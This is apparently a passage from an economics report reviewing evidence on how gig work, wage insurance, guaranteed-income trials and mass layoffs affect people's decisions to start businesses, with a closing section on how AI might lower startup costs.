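Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2020), in *Launching with a Parachute*, studied whether this fallback led more Americans to start businesses. Uber began in San Francisco in 2010, and by the end of 2014 ride-hailing companies operated in 80 percent of US cities with at least 100,000 people. The study covers nearly 1,200 cities and towns, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. Ride-hailing reached these places at different times, so the researchers used difference-in-differences to compare places that already had it with places that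 did not yet.

New business registrations rose by 4 to 6 percent after ride-hailing arrived. Government-backed loans to newly registered businesses rose by a similar proportion, and Google searches for phrases such as "how to start a business" rose by about 7 percent.

Barrios and colleagues counted only incorporated businesses, which individual drivers rarely form, so the new businesses they found are unlikely to be just drivers. A count of all self-employed people could be misleading, because Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024) found in *Driving the Gig Economy* that ride-hailing greatly increased the rate at which people entered the taxi industry. Barrios and colleagues also cite a study by Gordon Burtch and colleagues, in which self-employment reported in surveys fell when gig platforms arrived. Some people who had been doing odd jobs probably switched to driving and no longer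 described themselves as self-employed.

A general boom in cities that were already growing when ride-hailing arrived is an unlikely explanation. Ride-hailing companies reached some cities earlier because of their population, incomes and unemployment, but past rates of business creation did not predict when they arrived. The researchers allowed each city to have its own trend, and found that average weekly wages did not rise after ride-hailing arrived.

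Other changes that came with the platforms are harder to rule out. Food delivery apps, for example, often followed ride-hailing and could have helped new restaurants find customers. The broad mix of new businesses and their locations within cities did not change much, which is some evidence against this explanation.

The evidence that gig work acted as insurance is indirect. Registrations rose more in cities where wage growth had been volatile, since a fallback should be worth more there. They also rose more in low-income cities, where extra earnings could help a founder through the first months. But the registration data do not show whether the founders ever drove or considered driving.

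Gig work can also teach people how to run a business. In *Entrepreneurship and the Gig Economy*, Denes, Lagaras and Tsoutsoura (2025) used American tax returns to follow gig workers who later founded firms. Gig workers were more likely than others to start a firm, often in an industry similar to their gig work. Their firms were less likely to survive but performed better. The researchers attribute this mainly to learning on the job. But people who can fall back on gig work might choose riskier businesses and give up sooner on bad ones, which could produce the same pattern. Learning also can't explain any effect on founders who never do gig work but know that they could.

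### How wage insurance works

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes another at lower pay. If the old wage is *w*₀, the new wage is *w* and the scheme covers a share *φ* of the gap, the payment is

*φ*(*w*₀ − *w*) if *w* is below *w*₀, and nothing otherwise.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) evaluated the wage insurance in Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for people who lost jobs because of foreign competition. It paid half the difference between a worker's old and new wages for up to two years. Someone who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 received $5,000 a year. Total payments were capped at $10,000, so someone who went from $50,000 to $30,000 reached the cap in one year. Workers had to be at least 50 when they started the new job, and the job could pay no more than $50,000 a year. The programme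 ended in 2022.

The researchers compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after they turned 50. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which reduces employment. To account for this, the researchers subtracted the change at 50 among workers whose employers' layoffs had not qualified for the programme. The full data cover 76,500 workers.

Eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, and the effect disappeared after about four years. Over those four years, not counting the insurance payments, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more in total than ineligible workers, who averaged $68,630. Eligible workers also found their next job about three months sooner.

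About half of the effect depends on the adjustment for disability benefits. Two years after the job loss, employment among workers in the programme was 8.8 percentage points higher just above age 50 than just below it, while among the comparison workers it was 7.7 points lower. Employment among workers in the programme fell at 55, when disability rules loosen again but wage insurance does not change, which supports the adjustment. The effect is substantial even without the adjustment.

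Hyman and colleagues estimate that the government saved about $10,800 per eligible worker through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue. The payments cost roughly $3,000 per eligible worker, plus a small amount for administration. The programme therefore more than paid for itself, but a much larger one might not. If wage insurance covered most people who lose their jobs, some would take jobs that other unemployed people would have got.

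Schemes elsewhere did less well. A Canadian trial covered 75 percent of the gap but required people to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and its effects were modest. A German scheme required people to apply before starting the new job, and few did.

### Risk or a quicker return to safe work?

In theory, wage insurance can do both. Suppose someone with the logarithmic utility used in earlier examples has lost a job that paid 60. They can take a safe job paying 45 or enter a new occupation that is equally likely to pay 65 or 30. The new occupation is worth as much to them as a guaranteed 44.2, so they take the safe job. If wage insurance covers half of any drop from their old pay, the safe job brings in 52.5. The new occupation brings in either 65 or 45, which is worth a guaranteed 54.1 to them, so they choose it instead.

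But the insurance also makes both jobs more attractive than continuing to search. It halves the reward for holding out for better pay, as long as that pay is below the old wage. If the scheme doesn't cover business income, it also makes a job more attractive than starting a business.

The American results point more to a quicker return to work than to greater risk-taking. Workers eligible for wage insurance were no more likely than others to change industry, although supporters had hoped it would help people move from declining industries into growing ones. About 63 percent of those who found work had changed industry within three years. Eligible workers also did not move to younger firms or get faster pay rises.

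Workers covered by wage insurance did not start their new jobs on lower pay, possibly because finding work sooner made up for being less selective. People in their thirties might respond differently, since they have longer to benefit from learning a new occupation. The study also can't show whether wage insurance discouraged people from starting businesses, because its data come from employers' records, which exclude self-employment.

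### If the old occupation disappears

Someone who has already been laid off has no job to reserve, and a founder on leave loses the fallback if the employer abolishes the post. But if the job was going to disappear anyway, staying in it is also worth less. In the earlier example, suppose the job ends after a year and the next one pays 50. Staying then brings in 510 over ten years, while trying the business brings in 578. The founder has more reason to try the business, even though losing the reserved job makes them worse off.

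Gig work does not depend on a worker's old occupation, so it can remain available when that occupation disappears. Its value falls if many displaced workers compete for the same customers, or if driving jobs are the ones that disappear.

Wage insurance can also work when an occupation disappears, because the payment depends on what the person used to earn. Hyman and colleagues suggest that it could help workers displaced by automation. But it pays nothing to someone who can't find another job, and the American version was far too short to cover a permanent fall in pay. A 50-year-old whose pay fell from $50,000 to $30,000 a year and who worked until 65 would lose $300,000 in wages and receive $10,000 from the insurance.

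## Guaranteed cash and new businesses

Unlike wage insurance, which pays only people who accept a lower-paid job, unconditional cash arrives whatever the recipient does, so it gives founders something to live on before their businesses have customers. In trials in rural Mexico and Kenya, regular payments led more people to work for themselves. The most detailed American trial found more interest in starting a business but no clear increase in the number of people who did.

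### Three years of $1,000 a month

From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profit organisations paid 1,000 low-income people in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month without conditions. A control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. The research organisation OpenResearch evaluated the payments with university economists. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, last revised January 2026) reports the effects on work and business.

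Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes of at most three times the poverty line. Their household income averaged about $29,900 in 2019, so $1,000 a month raised it by about 40 percent. The larger payment was assigned at random, and 96 percent of participants answered the final survey, so the results are unlikely to be due to pre-existing differences between the groups or to people dropping out.

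Recipients became slightly more willing to take risks. The researchers measured risk aversion by having participants choose between coin-flip gambles. On their scale, 1 corresponds to the logarithmic utility of the earlier examples, and higher numbers mean more caution. The control group averaged 1.82, and the payments lowered this by 0.16, to 1.66. Someone at 1.82 would need a guaranteed income of at least 80.8 to give up a business equally likely to earn 120 or 60, and someone at 1.66 would need at least 81.6.

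Interest in business rose too. In the control group, 58 percent had an idea for a business, and the share was 4 percentage points higher among recipients. But the payments made practically no difference to the share who had ever started or helped to start a business, which was about 30 percent in the control group. They did not raise income from self-employment either. The businesses that recipients started were small, such as a T-shirt printing business or a vending machine in an apartment block.

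The trial does not rule out a useful effect. The margin of error allows for a rise of up to 2.5 points, which would be large given that 2 to 3 percent of Americans become business owners in a typical year. The estimate also grew over time and narrowly missed statistical significance in the third year. The survey question would also miss some new ventures, because about 30 percent of participants had already started or helped to start a business before the larger payments began, and starting another would not change their answer.

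A lack of money may still have kept people from starting businesses. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) reports that lower-income recipients showed more interest in starting a business, but higher-income recipients were more likely to buy materials for one. OpenResearch suggests that the cash was enough mainly for people who could combine it with other resources.

### Black recipients and women

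In the third year, 43 percent of Black recipients had ever started or helped to start a business, compared with 34 percent of Black people in the control group. Among women, 36 percent of recipients had done so, compared with 31 percent of the control group. OpenResearch reports these differences as relative increases of 26 and 15 percent.

Both results need confirmation. Vivalt and colleagues had planned to compare the effects on entrepreneurship only by age and education, and OpenResearch's *How Unconditional Cash Transfers Filled The Gap* calls the result for Black recipients exploratory. Researchers who examine many groups in each of three years will probably find a striking difference somewhere by chance. The groups are also fairly small. With about 300 Black recipients and 600 Black people in the control group, the margin of error on the 9-point difference is about 7 points either way.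 For women, the margin is about 4 points on a 5-point difference.

The two results may overlap, because both include Black women. Some of the difference may also predate the payments. Before the trial's main phase, 31.6 percent of future recipients had started or helped to start a business, compared with 29.6 percent of the control group. That gap could easily be due to chance, but the third-year figures include those earlier businesses.

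Limited access to loans could plausibly explain a larger effect among Black recipients. OpenResearch notes that Black entrepreneurs apply for business loans more often than white entrepreneurs but are less likely to get them, and suggests that the payments took the place of loans. If so, the cash relieved a liquidity constraint that was less severe for other recipients. Testing this would require a new trial with more Black participants and a prediction made in advance.

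### Work, job search and leisure

Recipients also worked less. In the control group, 63 percent had a job, and the payments lowered that share by 4.1 percentage points. They also reduced working time by about 1.3 hours a week, from an average of 30. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. A recipient's household got $11,400 a year more in payments than a control household and earned about $3,200 less, so it was still about $8,200 better off.

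The fall in employment is more certain than its size. It was 2.3 percentage points in the surveys and 6.6 in employers' records, and the 4.1-point estimate combines the two. In the first version of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues estimated a fall of 2.0 points. Employers' records leave out most contract and gig work, so they would exaggerate the fall if recipients had moved into such work. The surveys show no sign that they did.

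Participants recorded their days in a phone app, and leisure time increased the most. Vivalt and colleagues found no measurable increase in time spent on childcare, job search or self-improvement, and no significant rise in college enrolment. Some benefits at home may not show up as extra hours. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents who received the payments reported supervising their children more closely.

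Few recipients seem to have given up on work. The share who had recently looked for a job was 6 points higher than the control group's 60 percent, although recipients may have sent fewer applications. Their spells without a job lasted 0.8 months longer on average than the control group's 7.8 months.

Contrary to the prediction of Acemoglu and Shimer's theory, recipients do not seem to have used that time to hold out for better jobs. Their answers about pay, benefits, training, schedules and treatment by supervisors showed no overall improvement. The results rule out an average gain of more than 58 cents an hour, on hourly pay of about $17. Recipients were 1.8 percentage points more likely to move to a different labour market than the control group, of whom 12 percent moved, but the places they moved to offered no better prospects on average.

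The criticism that cash makes people passive is partly right. The payments reduced working hours by about 4 percent, and the people who worked less did not measurably put the time into businesses, study or a better job. But the reduction was modest, and the difference in employment shrank after the payments ended.

Other American pilots have generally not reduced employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, counts at least 122 pilots since 2017. In the 30 randomised trials with published employment results, the share of people in work rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Many pilots paid less than OpenResearch's partners did, or paid for a shorter time. Vivalt and colleagues note, for example, that payments of $333 a month to new mothers and $400 a month in Chelsea, Massachusetts, had no measurable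 effect on employment.

### Trials and dividends elsewhere

The payments that researchers have studied differ in size, length and whether a recipient's neighbours also got them.

| Place | Recipients | Payment | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois and Texas | 1,000 low-income adults | $1,000 a month | 3 years |
| Germany | Just over 100 adults living alone | €1,200 a month | 3 years |
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed adults | €560 a month, replacing a benefit of the same size | 2 years |
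| Rural Mexico | Poor families in chosen villages | Grants that depended on children's schooling | While the family qualified |
| Rural Kenya | All adults in 195 villages | About $22.50 a month, or about $500 at once | 2 or 12 years for monthly payments |
| Alaska | All residents | A yearly dividend ($1,606 in 2019) | Permanent |

### Money now or money later

Mexico's Progresa programme paid poor rural families whose children attended school and health check-ups. The government started it in randomly chosen villages, which let researchers compare them with villages that joined later. *Liquidity, Risk, and Occupational Choices* (Bianchi and Bobba, 2013) found that the payments significantly increased entry into entrepreneurship.

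They then examined whether people responded more to the money they already had or to the money they expected. The school grants depended on children's ages, so equally poor families could receive different amounts now and expect different amounts later. Suppose one family has a child in the last year that qualifies for a grant, and another has a child who will start to qualify next year and can expect grants for several years. If a lack of start-up money is the main obstacle to starting a business, the first family should be more likely to start one, because it has cash now. If the main obstacle is fear of failure, the second family should be more likely to, because the future grants will support it if the business fails.

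Bianchi and Bobba found that people's choice of work responded significantly more to future payments than to current ones. They conclude that the programme mainly made people more willing to bear risk. The result is good evidence that a lack of cash was not the only obstacle, though some families may have borrowed from relatives or shopkeepers against the grants they expected. The wealth channel may also explain part of the response.

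The Kenyan trial points more towards a lack of cash. It covered 14,474 households in 295 villages, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*. The charity GiveDirectly promised every adult monthly payments for 12 years in 44 villages and for two years in 80. In another 71 villages, it paid a lump sum worth about as much as the two years of payments. The other 100 villages were the control group.

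Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) report in *Universal Basic Income* that, after about two years, the villages with the long-term payments had more businesses, with higher revenues and profits. People did not work less overall, but they moved from wage work to self-employment. The lump sum had similar or larger economic effects. The effects of the two-year payments were noticeably smaller, even though those villages had received as much money by then as the villages promised 12 years of payments.

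At that point, the two monthly groups differed only in what they expected to receive later. So in Kenya, as in Mexico, a promise of future money changed what people did. But people who got the lump sum, with no more payments to come, did at least as well as people whose 12 years of payments would total more than $3,000. For many lump-sum recipients, the main obstacle was probably raising a large sum at once.

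Many people in the long-term group got around this by joining rotating savings clubs, whose members pay in every month and take turns receiving the whole pot (Michigan Public, 2023). If 20 people each pay in $10 a month, one of them gets $200 every month, enough to buy stock for a small shop. Someone with 12 years of guaranteed income can commit to such a club more easily than someone whose payments will soon end. Banerjee and colleagues likewise think the results fit people who plan ahead for large investments but find it hard to save or borrow.

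Unemployed founders in France can take their benefits monthly or as a lump sum, and the better-prepared founders tend to choose the lump sum. In Kenya, villages were randomly assigned to a type of payment, so the advantage of the lump sum can't be due to better founders choosing it. The Kenyan result still may not apply in France, where most people have a bank account and many can borrow.

When the pandemic came, Kenyan recipients lost the extra income from their new businesses, but *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) found that they suffered somewhat less from hunger, sickness and depression than people without the payments. This is how an income floor should work if it encourages risk-taking. People earn their living in less certain ways, and the floor limits the harm when their income falls.

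### Basic income in Finland and Germany

In 2017 and 2018, Finland replaced the basic unemployment benefit of 2,000 randomly chosen people with a payment of the same size, which they kept even if they found a job or started a business. Those who stayed unemployed got no extra money, so the trial tested the effect of removing a penalty for working. In *Removing Welfare Traps* (2022), Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen found no significant change in days worked during the first year. About 44 percent of recipients and 43 percent of the control group had some income from a job or a business that year. In 2018 the government introduced stricter rules for unemployed people, which makes the second year harder to interpret.

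The Finnish result seems to be only weak evidence against the idea behind the French reform of 2001, which also let people keep a benefit while running a business. The Finnish recipients were on the lowest level of unemployment benefit, and many had been out of work for a long time, whereas French founders often had a recent career and a benefit tied to their former wage. A guarantee of €560 a month may also be too small to make a business seem safe.

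In Germany, a trial that began in 2021 gave recipients €1,200 a month for three years. The researchers published their first results in 2025. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2026) found no effect on employment or on moves between jobs. Slightly more people worked part-time, but the increase was not statistically significant. Enrolment in training or education also rose slightly, so some recipients may have used the security to retrain.

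The German trial was too small to show much about new businesses. If 2 percent of people like its recipients normally start a business each year, only about six recipients would have started one over three years without the payments. Even three extra founders, a 50 percent increase, could be due to chance.

EconFIP's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), which some of the German researchers helped to write, treats individual autonomy as a central test of such programmes. By that test, a payment can succeed if it makes recipients freer to leave their jobs, even if most of them stay. This is close to the idea of economic agency, but it will not lead to many new firms if people rarely use that freedom.

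Payments that shrink as people earn more can reduce employment. In *The employment effects of a means-tested guaranteed income policy*, Verlaat, Todeschini and Ramos (2025) studied a randomised trial of a generous minimum income for poor families in Barcelona. After two years, recipients were 22 percent less likely to work than the control group. The effect was weaker when the payment fell more slowly as earnings rose. Recipients in Germany and the United States could keep the whole payment whatever they earned, which probably helps explain why they changed their work much less.

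### Payments to whole communities

Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared the state with a weighted mix of other states. The dividend had no effect on total employment, but it raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent. Jones and Marinescu suggest that the payments reduce the need to work but also create jobs, because residents spend the money at local businesses. In line with this, employment did better in industries that sell mainly to local customers.

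The same spending could help new businesses find customers. But $1,606 a year is only about $134 a month, and Feinberg and Kuehn (2019) point out in *Does a Guaranteed Basic Income Encourage Entrepreneurship?* that the dividend is too small for anyone to rely on fully. Alaska is therefore a good place to study a permanent payment to everyone, but it offers little evidence on whether founders would take more risk if they had a real income to fall back on.

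A Brazilian programme shows that cash can increase entrepreneurship among people who don't receive it. Ribas (2019), in *Liquidity Constraints, Spillovers, and Entrepreneurship*, separated the programme's direct effect on recipients from its indirect effect on their communities, and found that only the indirect effect increased the number of formal entrepreneurs. Recipients may have lent money to neighbours with better business ideas, or bought more from them. A trial that compared recipients with their neighbours would have missed this increase, or even made the cash look ineffective.

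All the neighbours of a new shopkeeper in the Kenyan villages had more money to spend, whereas the 1,000 recipients in Illinois and Texas were spread over 19 counties, so their potential customers were no richer than before. The Kenyan recipients also had much less access to credit and fewer good jobs to give up. In a Kenyan village, a small payment can therefore finance a business that is worth more than the available wage work. In Dallas or Chicago, $1,000 a month may cover neither the cost of setting up a similar business nor the wage a founder would lose.

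### Why a short trial can't test a permanent floor

A recipient in Illinois or Texas who started a business after two years had only 12 months of payments left. According to Vivalt and colleagues, the organisers reminded participants of the end date five times in the final year. The payments could help someone through a slow start, but could not support them if the business failed in its fourth year.

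At $1,000 a month, a three-year trial pays $36,000, while a permanent floor pays $420,000 between ages 30 and 65. The larger sum might lead people to take more risks, or to work much less. In Kenya, promising the same monthly payments for longer led to more business activity, so a short trial may underestimate the effect on founders.

The three-year trial may be a better guide to how a permanent payment would affect work. Recipients used nearly all of the money as it came, by spending more and working fewer hours. Standard economic theory predicts that people will save most of a payment they expect to stop after three years. Vivalt and colleagues calculated that, under this theory, recipients would have saved about 90 percent and spent only about $95 more a month. People who treat a temporary payment like ordinary income may not behave very differently when it is permanent.

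A trial of 1,000 people cannot show how wages, prices and taxes would change if everyone got the money. Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would cost some $3.2 trillion a year. Donors and non-profit organisations financed the trial, but the taxes to fund a universal payment would probably take a share of successful founders' profits. Employers might have to raise wages to keep staff, which would increase a new firm's costs and make a job more attractive than running a business. Local spending would rise, as in Alaska, but new firms would also take customers from one another and from existing businesses. These effects work in different directions, so it is unclear whether the trial overstates or understates what a universal floor would do.

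Trials can capture some of this by paying whole towns, as the Kenyan trial did with villages. An organiser of the German trial told UBIE, a European network that campaigns for basic income, that they were planning research on group effects for 2026. But even a town-wide trial relies on money from outside, so its residents do not pay the taxes that a national scheme would need.

The American participants were also not workers whose occupations had disappeared. About 58 percent had a job at the start, and wages for low-paid work rose quickly during the trial. The trial's research director, Elizabeth Rhodes, told SUCCESS magazine that the research had no connection to AI or its effects on work. Someone who leaves a job to start a business in such a market can usually find another job. Someone whose whole occupation is shrinking may not be able to, and may also find many former colleagues starting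 the same kind of business.

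## Starting a business when many people lose work at once

Most of the evidence on income and insurance floors comes from ordinary times. When layoffs are widespread, founders have less to fall back on and customers have less to spend. But people without jobs have less to lose by starting a business.

In the earlier example, a business earns 120 if it succeeds and 10 if it fails, and a floor tops up failed founders to 60. If a slump cuts the chance of success from 50 to 30 percent, the business earns only 43 on average, but an unemployed person still values it as much as a guaranteed 73.9 and starts it. Average output would fall by 22 if that person turned down a job paying 65 to do this. In a slump there may be no such job, and the business then adds 43 on average, unless it only takes customers from others. Mass unemployment can therefore lower the average earnings of the businesses that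 a floor encourages, while also reducing the output the economy gives up when people start them.

### Entry after a job loss

Unemployed people may differ from people who keep their jobs, so a high rate of business creation among them doesn't prove that losing a job caused it. Røed and Skogstrøm (2010), in *Creative Unemployment*, reduced this problem by studying Norwegian bankruptcies. They followed about 150,000 full-time employees aged up to 50 who worked at the end of 2001 in private firms with at least 25 staff. They left out owners, board members and chief executives, who might have caused a bankruptcy. They compared people whose firm went bankrupt in the next four years with people whose firm stayed stable or grew. They grouped workers by their employer in 2001 rather than at the time of the bankruptcy, so the sample still included those who saw trouble coming and left early.

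| Situation in 2005 | Men, stable firm | Men, bankrupt firm | Women, stable firm | Women, bankrupt firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a business | 2.4% | 6.7% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Working as an employee | 87.2% | 67.7% | 80.8% | 48.3% |
| Not working | 10.4% | 25.6% | 18.2% | 49.1% |

Røed and Skogstrøm estimate that an employer's bankruptcy raised business ownership by 3.7 percentage points among men and 1.8 points among women, after adjusting for age, education, industry and other differences. These are increases of 155 and 180 percent, the same as in the published version, *Job Loss and Entrepreneurship* (Røed and Skogstrøm 2014). The effect of losing a job is probably larger, because about a fifth of the workers in stable firms also lost their jobs. However, in firms with at least 50 employees, the estimate for men falls to 2.3 points and the estimate for women is not statistically significant.

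Few people who lose a job go on to run a business, even when the percentage increase in business ownership is large. Compared with men in stable firms, about four more of every 100 men whose employer went bankrupt ran a business in 2005, and about 15 more had no work.

About three quarters of the people who had tried running a business since 2001 were still doing so in 2005, whether or not their old employer had failed. The median founder from a bankrupt firm earned 7 percent less than before the bankruptcy, though 43 percent of these founders earned more. The median founder from a stable firm earned 3 percent more than before. But people who leave a secure job usually expect to gain from it, whereas founders from bankrupt firms had already lost their pay. It would be more useful to compare their earnings with what they would have earned if they had looked for another job.

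Just over half of these founders ran limited companies, which added an average of six to seven jobs each, including the founder's own. The net gain was probably smaller, because Hombert and colleagues found that new firms in France displaced almost as many jobs as they created.

After the Norwegian bankruptcies, people started businesses because they had lost a wage, not because they were protected against failure. A Swedish reform that weakened job security also led people who were still employed to start businesses. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Risky business*, it raised entry into business by 2.25 percentage points, or 33 percent, over five years.

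This seems to contradict the Canadian finding that a longer right to return to a job led more mothers to work for themselves. But ordinary job security protects people only while they stay in the job, whereas the Canadian right protected them while they were away. People can be led to start a business either because their job has become less secure or because they would lose less if the business failed. A rise in new businesses during mass layoffs is therefore weak evidence that a floor has worked, since people may have had no better option.

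### How well the businesses do

The quality of businesses started in hard times depends heavily on who loses work. In *Forced Entrepreneurs*, Hacamo and Kleiner (2022) studied the careers of 640,000 Americans and found that people who graduated from college when unemployment was high were more likely to start a firm. Their firms were also more likely than those of other founders to survive, innovate and attract venture capital.

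In a 2020 draft of *Forced Entrepreneurs*, Hacamo and Kleiner compared graduates of the same sex, college and subject who finished a year apart. When state unemployment was 10 percentage points higher at graduation, the share who became founders rose by 2.1 points, from a base of 2.2 percent. A 10-point rise is extreme, and a 5-point rise would add about one founder per 100 graduates. The sample contains unusually many people from selective colleges, and about 15 percent of their firms received venture capital, nearly five times the usual rate. The data come from LinkedIn profiles, where some people may leave out a business that quickly failed.

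The two versions explain the success of these firms differently. For the draft, Hacamo and Kleiner surveyed more than 1,100 people and found that founders who had graduated into weak labour markets were more cautious than other founders, but no less able. This fits Kihlstrom and Laffont's theory that capable people stay in jobs because they dislike risk. The published version attributes the firms' success to weak labour markets hitting high earners hardest, because high earners start better firms. Both explanations may be true, but only the first suggests that insurance would bring in good founders who had been too cautious to start.

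High earners also stand out in *Destructive Creation at Work* (Babina 2019), which studies Americans who left financially distressed employers to start firms. Their firms paid better, created more jobs and survived longer than typical new ones. Jobs at these start-ups offset 33 percent of the jobs lost at the distressed firms.

In *Aiming Low*, d'Astous, Garané and Scholnick (2025) used Canadian tax records to study a broader group, workers who had been in their job for at least three years and whose employer laid off 30 percent or more of its staff. Ownership of unincorporated businesses rose by up to 2.5 percentage points more among them than among similar workers who did not lose their jobs in a mass layoff. The researchers also compared the new businesses with those of similar founders who started in the same year and industry but had not been part of a mass layoff.

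Over their first five years, unincorporated businesses made about C$2,300 a year more in profit if their founder had lost a job, even though their revenue was C$22,000 lower. Incorporated businesses made about C$30,000 a year less in profit if their founder had lost a job. d'Astous and colleagues suggest that voluntary founders of small businesses accept lower profits because they enjoy being their own boss, while people who have lost a job need the money. Larger businesses need capital and contacts that displaced workers may lack. In line with this, displaced workers' incorporated businesses did better if many of their former colleagues had owned a business.

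d'Astous and colleagues conclude that displaced workers may do better to "aim low". That goes further than the evidence, because founders chose their own legal form. Someone who struggled with an incorporated engineering firm might have struggled just as much without incorporating.

### Nokia's layoffs in Finland

Nokia's decline is a rare case in which a technological shock displaced thousands of skilled workers who received generous support. After the iPhone and Android appeared in 2007, Nokia's Finnish workforce fell from about 23,000 to 5,000 in six years. Workers who left voluntarily during layoff negotiations typically received between 6 and 18 months' salary. From 2011 Nokia also offered training and help with job search, as well as a grant of €10,000 to €25,000 to each worker who started a business.

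*The Aftermath of a Superstar Firm Collapse* (Barrios-Fernández, Harju and colleagues, 2024) found that 9 percent of Nokia's high-skilled workers started a firm after losing their jobs, compared with 3 to 4 percent of similar workers who lost jobs elsewhere. The researchers estimate that the 2011 programme accounts for about 2 percentage points of the 9 percent. Severance pay and the skills and contacts people had gained at Nokia may explain some of the rest.

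Only 3 to 4 percent of Nokia's low-skilled workers started a firm, even though they too could get severance pay and use the programme. Money seems to have helped mainly people who already had a skill or product to sell. The new firms were slightly less likely to survive than other firms, but after eight years the survivors had similar revenue, staff numbers and productivity to the others. Offering cash to more founders did not clearly lower the quality of the founders.

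Most of the laid-off Nokia workers did not start a business, and as a group they fared worse than similar people who had lost jobs at other firms. Three years after the layoffs, the Nokia workers were about 5 percentage points more likely to be unemployed, and their income had fallen by 10 percent more. The support probably reduced the harm to some of the most skilled workers without solving the problem for the rest.

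### Recessions and the kind of business people start

The number of new business owners nationwide can rise in a recession even if fewer people see good opportunities. Fairlie and Fossen report that the number of new American business owners rose by about 85,000 a month between 2006 and 2010, and that people who had been unemployed made up 63 percent of the increase. From 2013 to 2015, as the labour market recovered, the number rose by another 104,000 a month, and the whole increase came from people who had not been unemployed.

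In both the United States and Germany, necessity entry rises strongly with unemployment, while opportunity entry tends to fall slightly or stay the same. Part of the rise in necessity entry occurs simply because more people are unemployed. If the number of unemployed people doubles and each is as likely as before to start a business, the number of necessity founders also doubles, even if nobody has become more willing to take a risk.

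German founders who had been unemployed were also more likely to work alone: three quarters did, compared with 53 percent of other founders. This helps explain how the United States could gain new business owners during the Great Recession while the creation of firms with employees fell sharply, as Decker and Haltiwanger (2023) note in *Surging Business Formation in the Pandemic*.

### What the pandemic can show about floors

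The pandemic brought a much larger floor and far more new businesses. In March 2020 Congress passed the CARES Act, which sent many adults $1,200, extended unemployment benefits and provided forgivable loans to small firms. Temporary benefits also covered self-employed people, whom American unemployment insurance normally excludes. But the virus and the lockdowns changed what people bought and where they worked at the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the money.

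*How is COVID Changing the Geography of Entrepreneurship?* (Fazio, Guzman and colleagues, 2021) covers business registrations in eight states. By late March 2020, weekly registrations had fallen to 57 percent of their level a year earlier. They began to recover around the time the CARES Act passed, and continued to rise after the first cheques went out in mid-April. They jumped again at the end of December, when Congress approved payments of $600. In 2020 as a whole, 250,000 more businesses registered than in 2019, an increase of 21 percent.

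The timing suggests a link, and the pattern was similar in states with very different infection rates and restrictions. But registrations would probably have recovered from the first shock eventually, and Fazio and colleagues present the link as a correlation. The growth came mainly from partnerships and limited liability companies, which are often local businesses. Registrations of companies incorporated in Delaware, the usual choice of founders who seek outside investors, stayed close to their 2019 level.

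Growth was strongest in Black neighbourhoods, especially those with higher incomes. If the payments had worked mainly by easing a shortage of cash, one might expect the largest response in the poorest areas, although people there may have needed the money for rent. Fazio and colleagues also mention the wave of public support for Black-owned businesses in 2020. The American cash trial also found tentative signs of a larger effect among Black recipients, but both results are too uncertain to confirm each other.

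Guzman (2023) pointed out in *Discussion*, a response to Decker and Haltiwanger, that no federal programme for small businesses was aimed at new firms. The loans went to existing firms and, by keeping competitors open, may have made it harder for new firms to enter the market. But the relief payments gave customers more to spend, which would help new firms whether or not their founders felt more secure.

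Decker and Haltiwanger tracked business formation using applications for the tax number that American employers need. Applications reached a record in July 2020, fell back, and rose again from early 2021. In September 2023, applications from businesses likely to hire were still more than 30 percent above their 2019 level. Many applications led to real businesses. The annual number of workplaces opened by new firms was 21 percent higher in early 2022 than in early 2019.

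Across states and counties, business applications were closely linked to the number of people who quit their jobs, and only weakly to layoffs. If benefits for laid-off workers had driven the surge, applications should have risen most where layoffs did. Americans who quit can't usually claim unemployment benefits. They may have relied on savings or on their chances of finding another job, since employers were short of staff. Some may also have quit to join a new firm rather than start one.

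Demand had also clearly changed. Applications rose most in industries such as online retail, and more in suburbs than in city centres, which fits the move to working from home. The extra federal unemployment benefits ended in September 2021, but applications remained high two years later.

The floor may have mattered more in the 2020 surge than in the later one. Nearly all of that year's rise in Fairlie's survey measure came from people who had been unemployed, many of whom suddenly had time and some income. Decker and Haltiwanger found early signs that fewer of the 2020 business applications led to firms with employees. The surge from 2021 lasted longer, and it came when people who left a job had a good chance of finding another.

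Business creation boomed during the pandemic alongside very generous support, which counts against the fear that such support makes people passive. But the boom alone can't tell us how many of the new businesses were started because of the support. A better test would compare people in the same place and industry who received different amounts of help.

### How AI could change the odds

AI could make it cheaper to start a business but harder to earn a living from one. A founder who uses AI to write software, prepare advertisements and answer customers may need fewer employees and less capital. If the tools for a business cost 5 instead of 20, more people can afford to start one. Equipment grants then matter less than before, relative to help with living costs in the first months, which the French top-up partly covers.

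But competitors save the same 15. In the French researchers' model, new firms push down prices most when people have similar talent. AI may narrow differences in ability in some trades, so customers could get most of the gain. Successful firms may also hire fewer people, which would make hiring a less reliable sign of a good business.

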